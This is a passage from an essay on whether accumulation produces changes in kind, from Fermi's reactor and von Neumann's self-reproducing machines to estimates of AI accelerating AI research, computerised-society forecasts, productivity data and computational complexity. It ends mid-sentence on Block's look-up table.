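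In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi showed that such a threshold can be predicted by measuring the right quantity. His team in Chicago built the first pile out of layers of graphite and uranium and counted neutrons as it grew. The counts rose by larger and larger steps. Fermi plotted a figure based on the inverse of the count, which fell steadily towards zero, and used it to predict which layer would make the pile critical. When the pile started up, *k* was about 1.0006. The neutrons took around a minute to double, because a small share of them emerge seconds after the atom splits, leaving plenty of time to push in the control rods. So *k* determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes.

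### Von Neumann's self-building machine

Von Neumann argued that the threshold was one of complexity, first in a lecture in September 1948 and again in five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. His editor, Arthur Burks, reconstructed the Illinois lectures from a poor transcript and published them after von Neumann's death as part of von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

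A factory is normally more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that machines that build machines would produce simpler and simpler ones. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some of their descendants have become far more complicated. Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum level of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they can build equally or more complicated ones.

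His design shows how this is possible. It uses a constructor, which can build any machine from a coded description of it and a supply of parts, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller. The three together, which we can call *D*, carry a description of *D* on something like a tape. The machine reproduces in three steps:

1. The controller passes the description to the constructor, which builds a new *D*.
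2. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. The controller attaches the duplicate to the new *D* and releases it.

The result is a second machine with its own description, which can do the same again. Because the copier duplicates the description, the description needs to cover only *D*. If it had to cover the whole machine, tape included, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on for ever. The machine uses the description once as instructions and once as an object to copy. Cells treat DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann gave his first lecture five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

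The same design can build something more complicated than itself. If the tape describes *D* plus some extra device *F*, a machine without *F* will build one that has it, and the new machine will pass *F* on. Crossing the threshold makes this growth in complexity possible but does not guarantee it, because something must still produce the longer description. Von Neumann suggested random changes to the tape. Most would do harm, but some would alter *F* and leave the machine able to reproduce.

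Von Neumann used the number of parts as a rough measure of complexity, but it is a poor control quantity for this threshold. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a self-copying pattern of 86 cells on a grid, whereas the machine von Neumann planned for a similar grid would have needed many thousands. Langton's loop can build only more loops, while von Neumann's machine can build whatever its tape describes. This ability comes from how the machine's parts fit together, so a heap of a million girders and motors does not have it. His threshold is therefore a better example of a new mechanism than of quantity turning into quality.

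Adding parts can also make a machine less reliable. Burks notes in his preface that component reliability limits how complex a machine we can build. If each of a thousand parts works 99.9% of the time and the machine needs them all, it works only 37% of the time. Von Neumann gave a separate set of lectures in 1952 on how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

### Good's machine that designs machines

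Good, a British statistician, worked with Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War. His 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

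That claim is too strong, because a series of improvements can continue for ever and still have a ceiling. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 150. That machine designs one that scores 175, the next scores 187.5, and so on. Each is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires, but none reaches 200. Each gain is half the previous one, so *k* is 0.5. For an explosion, each gain must lead to another at least as large, and Good's definition does not ensure this.

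Good's threshold may also be in the wrong place, because no single person designs a modern computer or AI system. A machine could surpass every individual engineer and still do less than a company of several thousand engineers, although an owner with enough hardware could run thousands of copies of it. A machine that is worse than people at most things might also speed up the design of its successor. The feedback can therefore start well before Good's machine exists, and the useful question is how strong it is.

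### What lowers *k* in research

For AI research, *k* is the number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible by speeding up the research. As in a pile, it is the product of several factors. An improvement might save enough labour to find 1.6 more of the same size, if labour were all that research needed. If a shortage of computers for experiments reduces this by 30%, and the greater difficulty of the remaining problems reduces it by another 20%, *k* is 1.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.9, and the total response is about ten. If the labour saved were enough for 1.8 improvements instead of 1.6, *k* would be just above 1 and the response would be endless. The two figures differ by only one-eighth, and nobody knows the real factors that precisely.

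The labour saving is hard to estimate partly because AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A calculation by Thomas Kwa, published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how large the gap could be. If coding and other work don't easily substitute for each other, coding might have become at least 23 times as fast while researchers became only 2.75 times as productive overall, because the other work now takes up most of their time. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the calculation's assumptions.

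Faster researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster they would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from the growing amount of compute used in training, which better software does not speed up directly, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

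In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough, and criticises an Anthropic estimate that it takes to imply about fortyfold. If the relation is a simple power law, 10% more labour would speed up progress by about 4% on Redwood's figure, 3% on Cotra's and 2% on the one attributed to Anthropic. The disagreement is about how much of each gain is lost before it can produce another.

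Physical limits are harder to overcome with better software. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts and forecasters with strong records thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to speed up significantly. Even when asked to suppose that AI had surpassed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median expert gave a threefold acceleration in overall progress only a 20.5% chance, and the median forecaster gave it 18%.

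People can be a bottleneck too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Anthropic gives the best case for a high *k*. New ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at such work. In one of the company's regular tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight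 hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Both experiments also had a fixed goal and an automatic score, so neither tested the ability to choose what to work on, where Anthropic still finds a large gap between Claude and people.

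### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is one of three measurements that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes for public reporting. A news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. The company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each one on a scale adapted from Epoch AI's, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No task reached full autonomy. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises.

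This measures who does the work and bears only indirectly on *k*. The rise from 1% to 26% may also be partly due to the fixed-bar effect. More than 90% of the work was already at the level of collaboration or above, so a modest general improvement could have pushed many tasks over the bar at about the same time. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for computers.

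OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents do three days' work for each day its human researchers work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in a November interview. The term means using AI to develop its successors, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) recounts that Google had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model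 in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu's remarks do not measure how much self-improvement contributed to the gains, and a count of releases does not measure capability. Even if a good measure showed capability rising at a steady rate, *k* could still be above zero, because a constant *k* of 0.3 would also give a steady rate, though a higher one than the lab would have had without the feedback. A steady rate would count against a large recent rise in *k*, unless something else was slowing down at the same time.

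The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

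These numbers give a rough estimate of *k*. In the central estimate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplies the pace by 1.61. Suppose outside causes, such as new staff and new chips, contribute the same amount to each generation of models, and each improvement triggers *k* more in the next. AI's multiplier is then 1 + *k* after one round of feedback and approaches 1/(1 − *k*) after many. The table applies METR's 80% to each of its estimates.

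| Pace relative to earlier | Multiplier due to AI | *k* if one round has happened | *k* if the feedback has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 (central) | 1.61 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 2.10 | 1.10 | 0.52 |

Most of these values are well below 1. The exception uses the highest estimate and assumes that the feedback has only just begun. The calculation also treats *k* as fixed, though better models might raise it, and leaves out any help AI gave before October 2025. It does show that AI could double the pace of research without passing Turing's threshold. If the feedback has settled, a *k* of 0.5 would be enough, and progress would then continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

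Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its standard for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold. But people chose the factor of two, much as they might choose how few hairs make someone bald. Nothing else need change when progress reaches it, whereas passing *k* = 1 turns a process that dies out into one that grows.

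Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, and that simple extrapolation would give superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That would require *k* to rise above 1 and stay there as the easy ideas ran out. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. He also notes that the released models alone could fit a single step up with no change in the trend, and that the evidence for a faster trend comes from the unreleased ones.

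A bend in the curve can also have other causes. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up by about 90% in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models trained to reason step by step. To distinguish feedback from a new method like this, outsiders would need to know how much each generation of models contributed to the next. Fermi took similar readings as his pile grew, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative.

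## The computerised society: predictions of a new kind of social order

Von Neumann and Good looked for a threshold inside the machine, but from the 1960s other writers looked for one in society. They claimed that once computers were everywhere and connected, society would become different in kind, not just more efficient. The most ambitious early plan for such a society came from the Soviet Union, where students learned Engels's law of quantity and quality as official doctrine.

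### A network to run an economy

Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982), a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted to manage the entire Soviet economy through a computer network called OGAS, the All-State Automated System. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes a plan to connect one centre in Moscow to several hundred regional centres, and these to as many as 20,000 local centres in factories and other enterprises. Factories would send up figures on stocks and output, and planners would send back instructions.

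Glushkov believed that an economy needed machines to manage it once the work took more arithmetic than its people could do. He called this point the second information barrier, the first being the point at which one ruler could no longer keep track of everything. He estimated that managing the Soviet economy properly took about 10¹⁶ arithmetical operations a year, and that one person could do about a million by hand. The job would therefore need ten billion people, in a country of about 240 million. The Soviet economy was already past the second barrier, and its planners coped by approximating, bargaining and letting factory managers improvise.

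The plan had another threshold. It would work only if the government introduced it in full, according to Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026). Suppose a factory has ten suppliers, and planners can rely on its figures only if all ten are on the network. If half of all enterprises are connected, the chance of this is 0.1%. At 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few connections, although each costs about as much as the first. But the threshold can't have been absolute, because local centres and industries gained some benefit from mathematical planning without a national network, according to Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of a book by the historian Benjamin Peters.

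In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, recorded days before his death, Glushkov recalls drafting a plan for the network between 1962 and 1964 at the request of the Soviet leader Alexei Kosygin. He sent the draft to the government, which made no decision. Cost was one obstacle. The BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) gives estimates of 20 billion roubles and 300,000 workers. Computers were also scarce. In 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500, roughly one for every four of the planned local centres, while the United States had more than 62,000. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) says that the Moscow institute responsible for developing the concept received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school.

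In the conference paper *The Soviet Internet*, Peters blames rivalry between institutions. He rejects technical backwardness as the explanation because the Soviet military had working networks. Glushkov gives an example of this rivalry. Official orders required nine ministries to base 600 factory systems on a single design from a radio plant in Kuntsevo, but only one ministry fully did so. Others had their own systems and did not want to give them up. By the 1980s the country had many factory systems that could not exchange data.

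American officials had meanwhile taken the Soviet plans very seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union might have a radically new production technology by 1970. A CIA report of 1966 identified 350 computer centres that might become nodes of a network. Baltic Worlds points out that such centres rarely had more than one computer and that no network linked them. The number of centres was therefore a poor measure of progress towards a network.

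The arithmetic soon became feasible. The BESM-6, the leading Soviet computer of around 1970, did about a million operations a second, so about 320 of them could have done Glushkov's 10¹⁶ operations in a year. A single modern AI chip can do as many simple operations in about ten seconds. This increase in computing power has not led any country to adopt his kind of planning, which suggests that a lack of computing power was never the main obstacle. Planners also needed truthful figures from managers who had good reasons to misreport them, and ministries willing to share their information.

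### Many techniques, one system

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the most general version of the claim about connection in *The Technological System* (1977). By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including office procedures and advertising as well as machinery. Railways, banks, telephone services and armies had each developed their own techniques and adjusted to one another slowly, through people. Ellul argued that computers let each of them use the others' information directly, so a change in one could lead to changes in the rest without anyone having planned the overall result. He emphasised the combined effect of all the computers, which joined the separate techniques into one system. He distinguished this system from society, which still contained people and traditions that did not fit into it.

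The mathematics of random networks shows how gradual linking could produce a system fairly suddenly. In 1960 Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied large numbers of points linked at random. When the average number of links per point, *c*, is below one, the points form only small, separate clusters. Once *c* rises above one, a single giant cluster contains a share *S* of all the points, where *S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*). The same equation gives the chance that one of Turing's chains of ideas never dies out.

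| Average links per point | Share in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Close to 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

The share rises continuously from zero but starts rising abruptly, so this is a bend. However, it does not describe the change Ellul thought computers had made, which was that one organisation's machine could act on another's information without a clerk in between. The post and the telephone had put nearly every large organisation within reach of every other long before 1977, so the number of links is a poor guide to how far this new mechanism had spread.

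A year later two French civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, made the argument more practically in *The Computerization of Society* (1978), a report to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. They coined the word *télématique* for the merging of computers with telecommunications. Until then, computing had belonged mainly to large organisations. Nora and Minc expected small, cheap machines on telephone lines to make it as ordinary as electricity. But unlike electricity, an inert current, these networks would carry information and therefore power. They thought banks and insurers might need up to 30% fewer staff within ten years. They did not think the technology would determine what kind of society resulted, since networks could concentrate power or spread it. Much would depend on whether the French state or the American company IBM set the standards.

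France came close to testing this prediction in the 1980s, when its telephone administration gave away millions of Minitel terminals. People used them to look up numbers, book trains and exchange messages years before the web existed. West Germany had a similar service with far fewer users. If wide access to a network were enough to produce a new kind of society, the two countries should have looked very different by 1990, but it is hard to find a difference that large. French banks also did not lose anything close to 30% of their jobs in the decade after the report.

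### Living by the network

By the 1990s, the debate had shifted from what networks would do to how far people already lived through them. The Russian philosopher Anatoly Rakitov's optimistic book *The Philosophy of the Computer Revolution* (1991) set out conditions for an "information society". One was that anyone could get whatever information they needed through automated systems. In *Man in the Digitised World*, Rakitov (2016) found this largely true of anyone with a smartphone. He traced the digital world to the merger of fast computers and global networks, which had begun separately.

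Yet he was less sure by then that this amounted to a new kind of society. He argued that every human society runs on information and knowledge, so the term "information society" does not identify a particular one. He distinguished the digital world by its speed of transmission, size of memory, speed of search and global reach, all four of which are matters of amount. He also noted that the American writer Alvin Toffler had predicted in 1980 that office work would move to "electronic cottages" in the countryside, and that this had not happened.

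The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a test based on a society's dependence on information technology rather than on amounts of information. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) he divided the human past into three ages. In prehistory, people had no way of recording information. In history, they recorded and transmitted it, but their welfare depended mainly on other technologies, such as those for producing food and energy. In hyperhistory, machines also process information, and society can no longer function without them. Floridi gave two signs that a country has reached this stage: at least 70% of its output consists of intangible goods related to information, as in the G7 group of rich countries, and a cyberattack could seriously damage it.

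The second sign is better because it can be tested against events. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A failure of this kind could not have harmed anyone in 1950. But many of the hospitals carried on with pen and paper, so a society's dependence varies with how many of its services still have a fallback. Dependence grows as each service gives up its paper records, and there is no obvious point at which the society becomes a new kind of society. The figure of 70% is arbitrary, since Floridi does not show that anything else changes when a country reaches it.

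### Self-organisation and culture

Malinetskii, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025), researchers at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, make the claim most literally, writing that total computerisation led to a transition from quantity to quality and that the new quality was AI. They say programs could now contain billions of artificial neurons in hundreds of layers, and so could learn from the huge stock of digital records on the internet. They compare this with human vision, which has about 120 million light-sensitive rods, 7 million cones and no more than 20 stages of processing. The comparison shows that the programs are large, but the paper gives no size at which they became a different kind of thing.

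Malinetskii and colleagues mainly discuss what AI does to culture, using the theory of self-organisation, which studies how order arises in systems of many parts without outside direction. They regard language, religion, printing and the internet as tools that help strangers cooperate, and argue that computers have begun to damage this cooperation by flooding people with more information than they can use. In their view, AI could take society further towards total surveillance and a childlike public, or remain an assistant with clear limits. In the theory, a few variables called order parameters can come to govern all the others. Finding them for culture would provide the shorter description that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence, but Malinetskii and colleagues do not measure any.

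They do give a worked model of world population. In most species with plenty of food, growth is proportional to the number of individuals, *N*. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa proposed that human growth was proportional to *N*² because people also help each other to survive:

d*N*/d*t* = *N*² / (*τK*²), where *τ* is 42 years and *K* is 67,000.

The solution is *N* = *τK*² / (2025 − *t*), which becomes infinite in 2025.

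| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 37.7 | 7.8 |

The formula works well for most of the twentieth century and then fails. Malinetskii and colleagues accept that such formulas are approximations and that other limits take over near the date when the formulas predict infinite values. Any forecast that extends self-amplifying growth to infinity, including Good's intelligence explosion, could fail in the same way.

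Akhromeeva, Malinetskii and Posashkov (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem*, place humanity at a bifurcation, a point where a system's old course becomes unstable and it must take one of several new ones. A plastic ruler squeezed from both ends, for example, stays straight up to a certain load and then bows left or right, and a slight touch decides which. They draw the hopeful conclusion that small, well-aimed actions can now decide the future. An engineer can calculate the ruler's buckling load from its dimensions and stiffness, but nobody has a comparable formula for society. One sign they offer that humanity has reached this point is that two popular authors, Yuval Noah Harari and Max Tegmark, had become more worried.

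Their other evidence is just as weak. In the 2025 paper, one author recalls lecturing to about 250 first-year physics students, none of whom had heard of the poet and mathematician Omar Khayyam. This does not show that computers displaced anything without a comparison with students asked the same question in 1985. Both papers also repeat the investor Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that AI could replace about half of American workers in 10 to 15 years. The second paper appeared five years after the first but does not shorten the period.

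| Source | What increases | Supposed threshold | Sense of change in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glushkov | Calculation needed to manage an economy | More than the whole population could do by hand | New mechanism |
| Ellul | Direct exchange of information between techniques | Separate techniques become one system | New mechanism |
| Nora and Minc | Cheap computers on telephone lines | Computing spreads from large organisations to everyone | New description |
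| Rakitov | Speed, memory and reach | Computers and networks merge | New description, with doubts |
| Floridi | Dependence on machines that process information | Society cannot function without them | New description |
| Malinetskii and colleagues | Spread of computers, and size of neural networks | None given | New description |

### The case for continuity

The German media researcher Friedrich Krotz places the beginning of the story before computers. Krotz (2024), in *Digitalisation Today as the Capitalist Appropriation of People's Mental Labour*, starts in 1792, when the French government commissioned the mathematician Gaspard de Prony to produce volumes of mathematical tables. De Prony organised the work like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the methods, a second group turned them into forms and checked the results, and a third group, mostly unemployed barbers, did the sums. The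 barbers needed only to add and subtract. To find the next square number, for example, they could use

(*n* + 1)² = *n*² + *n*² − (*n* − 1)² + 2,

so that 3² and 2² give 9 + 9 − 4 + 2 = 16. One man filled in the starting numbers, the next did the first addition, and so on down the line.

Charles Babbage studied this organisation and designed machines to take over the third group's work. Krotz argues that computers have done the same ever since, dividing mental labour into small steps as factories divided physical labour. In his view, people in the same organisation could in principle also do whatever a computer takes over.

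The history is persuasive, and it explains why so much office work was ready for computers when they arrived. The weak point is the phrase "in principle". Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At Glushkov's rate of a million operations per person per year, eight billion people would need about 40 million years to do the same. Anderson's point about molecules too heavy to flip also applies here. A process that people could reproduce only over tens of millions of years differs in practice from de Prony's workshop, even if each step is the same.

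Krotz also argues from the parts to the whole. He writes that a computer has about two dozen basic instructions and so can do only what its programmers lay down. But the number of basic instructions shows little about what long sequences of them can do, just as a list of the elements shows little about what living things can do. Some of his examples are also out of date, such as his claim that a computer will never be able to program other computers for tasks that require broad knowledge of the world.

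Krotz denies that the machine is a new kind of thing, but he thinks its owners may be creating a new kind of economy. He expects a "qualitatively expanded capitalism", because companies can now use personal data to steer what people buy as well as how they work, and can automate their dealings with customers.

### What the productivity figures show

None of the six predictions in the table depends on a jump or a bend, the two senses that are easiest to check against figures. But a society reorganised around computers would probably produce more per hour of work. In 1987, however, the American economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The table gives approximate growth in output per hour in American businesses outside farming.

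| Period | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995–2005 | 3% | 23 |
| 2005–2019 | 1.5% | 47 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 |

Growth sped up in the mid-1990s, as businesses invested heavily in computers and the internet, and slowed ten years later, just before smartphones spread. Malinetskii and colleagues go too far when they conclude that computers played no economic role. They rely on multifactor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. Computers count as capital, so this measure is designed to exclude the gains that come just from giving workers more computers.

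Arithmetic explains part of Solow's paradox. Computers' contribution to economic growth is roughly their share of national income multiplied by the growth rate of the stock of computers. If computers account for 0.5% of income and the stock grows by 25% a year, they add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. When their share reaches 2%, the same growth in the stock adds 0.5 points. The effect can therefore be too small to see for years even when the computers work well.

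Reorganisation may explain the rest. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors, which in 1900 supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, decades after motors became available, once owners had built factories in which each machine had its own motor.

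AI has not yet changed the trend in US productivity growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen by 2.1% in a year. That was near the bottom of its range over the previous two years and below the average for the quarter-century after the Second World War, when few firms owned a computer. This does not rule out large effects in a few occupations. If AI doubled output per hour in work that takes up 5% of all hours, the national figure would rise by only about 2.6%, or half a point a year if the change took five years.

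In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will arrive only as fast as institutions adapt. One reason is that AI has advanced much further on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Glushkov had noticed the underlying problem in laboratories, observing that if processing the results takes half of an experiment's time, automating it can at most double the experiment's speed.

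Their argument has a limit, because institutions sometimes change suddenly. Surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid days in 2019 and about 60% in the spring of 2020. The share later settled at a little over a quarter. Computers and networks had hardly changed between 2019 and the jump in 2020, and they had already been good enough for Toffler's electronic cottages for years.

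## Thought experiments on whether size or speed can make a machine think

There is a strong argument that computers cannot change in kind by becoming larger or faster. In 1936 Turing described a machine that could imitate any other computing machine, given a coded description of it and enough blank tape. Ordinary computers have had this property, called universality, since the late 1940s, so a slow computer can work out anything a fast one can if it has enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, a computer from 1950 could do it with the right program and enough tape, and if thinking is something else, extra speed will not enable a computer to do it.

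GPT-3, for example, needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, two for each of its 175 billion parameters.

| Who does the arithmetic | Speed | Time for one token |
|---|---|---|
| A person working by hand, at Glushkov's estimate | 1 million operations a year | 350,000 years |
| A BESM-6 computer of around 1970 | 1 million a second | 4 days |
| A modern AI chip | 10¹⁵ a second | A third of a millisecond |

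With the same program and parameters, all three would produce the same token. Greater size or speed therefore doesn't expand what a computer can compute, but it could change how the computation is done and whether the answer arrives in time to be useful.

### Universality as a threshold

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the British physicist David Deutsch describes a threshold he calls the "jump to universality", at which gradual improvements to a system suddenly give it unlimited range. One of his examples is numerals. The largest common Roman numeral is M, for a thousand, so writing a million takes either a thousand Ms or a new symbol. In Indian numerals, where a digit's value depends on its place, ten symbols are enough to write any number.

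The Manchester Baby, which ran its first program in June 1948, reached universality with only 1,024 bits of memory. A cheap pocket calculator has more components but cannot run whatever program its owner likes. Universality, like von Neumann's threshold for self-copying machines, depends more on how the parts fit together than on how many there are. There is no second threshold of this kind for a computer a billion times larger than the Baby.

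Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that can be explained, and that a true AI could do the same, so the two would differ only in speed and memory. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that such an AI must be possible because a brain is a physical object, and a computer can simulate any physical object in as much detail as we like.

In the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, contributors object that brains and computers have finite memories and that "there is no jump to infinity". Strictly speaking, they are right, because a machine with a fixed memory cannot check whether the brackets match in every possible formula. Some formulas have more open brackets than it can count. Deutsch answers that people can add memory with pencil and paper, as computers can with disks. But then what a machine can do in practice depends on how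 much time and memory it has, which universality seemed to make unimportant.

### What a factor of a thousand changes

Engineers have tended to take those amounts more seriously. The American mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked at Bell Laboratories, thought that a tenfold change in a technology produces fundamentally new effects. According to Stuff Nobody Cares About's *In 1961 Dr. Richard W. Hamming Predicted The Harmful Effects of Computer Technology*, he told a symposium in December 1961 that computers were already a million times as fast as hand calculation and cost a thousandth as much. Bell Laboratories then ran about a tenth of its experiments on computers, and Hamming expected the share to reach nine-tenths. Computers change how scientists work by doing calculations that nobody would have started by hand, even though a person could do the same arithmetic.

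The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, calls any two things "utterly incomparable" if they differ in some respect by a factor of a hundred or more, and says that a factor of a thousand is beyond our imagination. A one-year-old crawls at about one mile an hour and a supersonic jet flies at a thousand, and neither can do what the other does. However, the jet also works differently from the child, and nobody could reach its speed by crawling faster. The example suggests that a thousandfold improvement usually requires a new mechanism. Computers are an unusual exception because a machine a thousand times as fast can run the same program unchanged.

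Dijkstra gives the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that engineers could not show that the circuit was correct by treating it as a sealed box, and had to examine its structure.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same test would now take about 18 seconds, some 20 billion times as fast as before. But modern processors multiply 64-bit numbers, which have a little over twice as many digits and form 2¹²⁸ pairs. Testing all of those pairs at the same speed would take about 10¹⁶ years, nearly a million times the age of the universe, so the extra digits have more than cancelled the gain in speed.

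Universality doesn't cover this kind of difference, but Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the difference matters to philosophy. He suspects that philosophers have made little use of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, partly because its specialists have failed to explain what it offers philosophy. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, *n*. They call a method efficient if the growth is polynomial, like *n*² or some other fixed power of *n*, and inefficient if it is exponential, like 2ⁿ. The table assumes a computer that does a billion steps a second.

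| Steps needed | Largest *n* in one day | Largest *n* on a machine 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 86 trillion | 86,000 trillion |
| *n*² | 9.3 million | 290 million |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 56 |

Aaronson considers such gaps so vast that we have to count them as qualitative, like the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. They also depend much less on the details of the machine than a twofold or threefold gap does.

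Aaronson admits there are exceptions. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Some growth rates also fall between the two classes. Still, polynomial methods have usually turned out to be practical and exponential ones impractical.

This is a good case for a difference in kind but a poor one for the power of accumulation. The thousandfold faster machine in the table still uses an exponential method, so the size of the problem it can handle grows by only ten. To do much better, someone has to find a different method.

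### Block's look-up table

The American philosopher Ned Block used exponential growth to design a machine that would talk like a person without any intelligence. He was attacking the view that being intelligent consists in being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes the machine roughly as follows:

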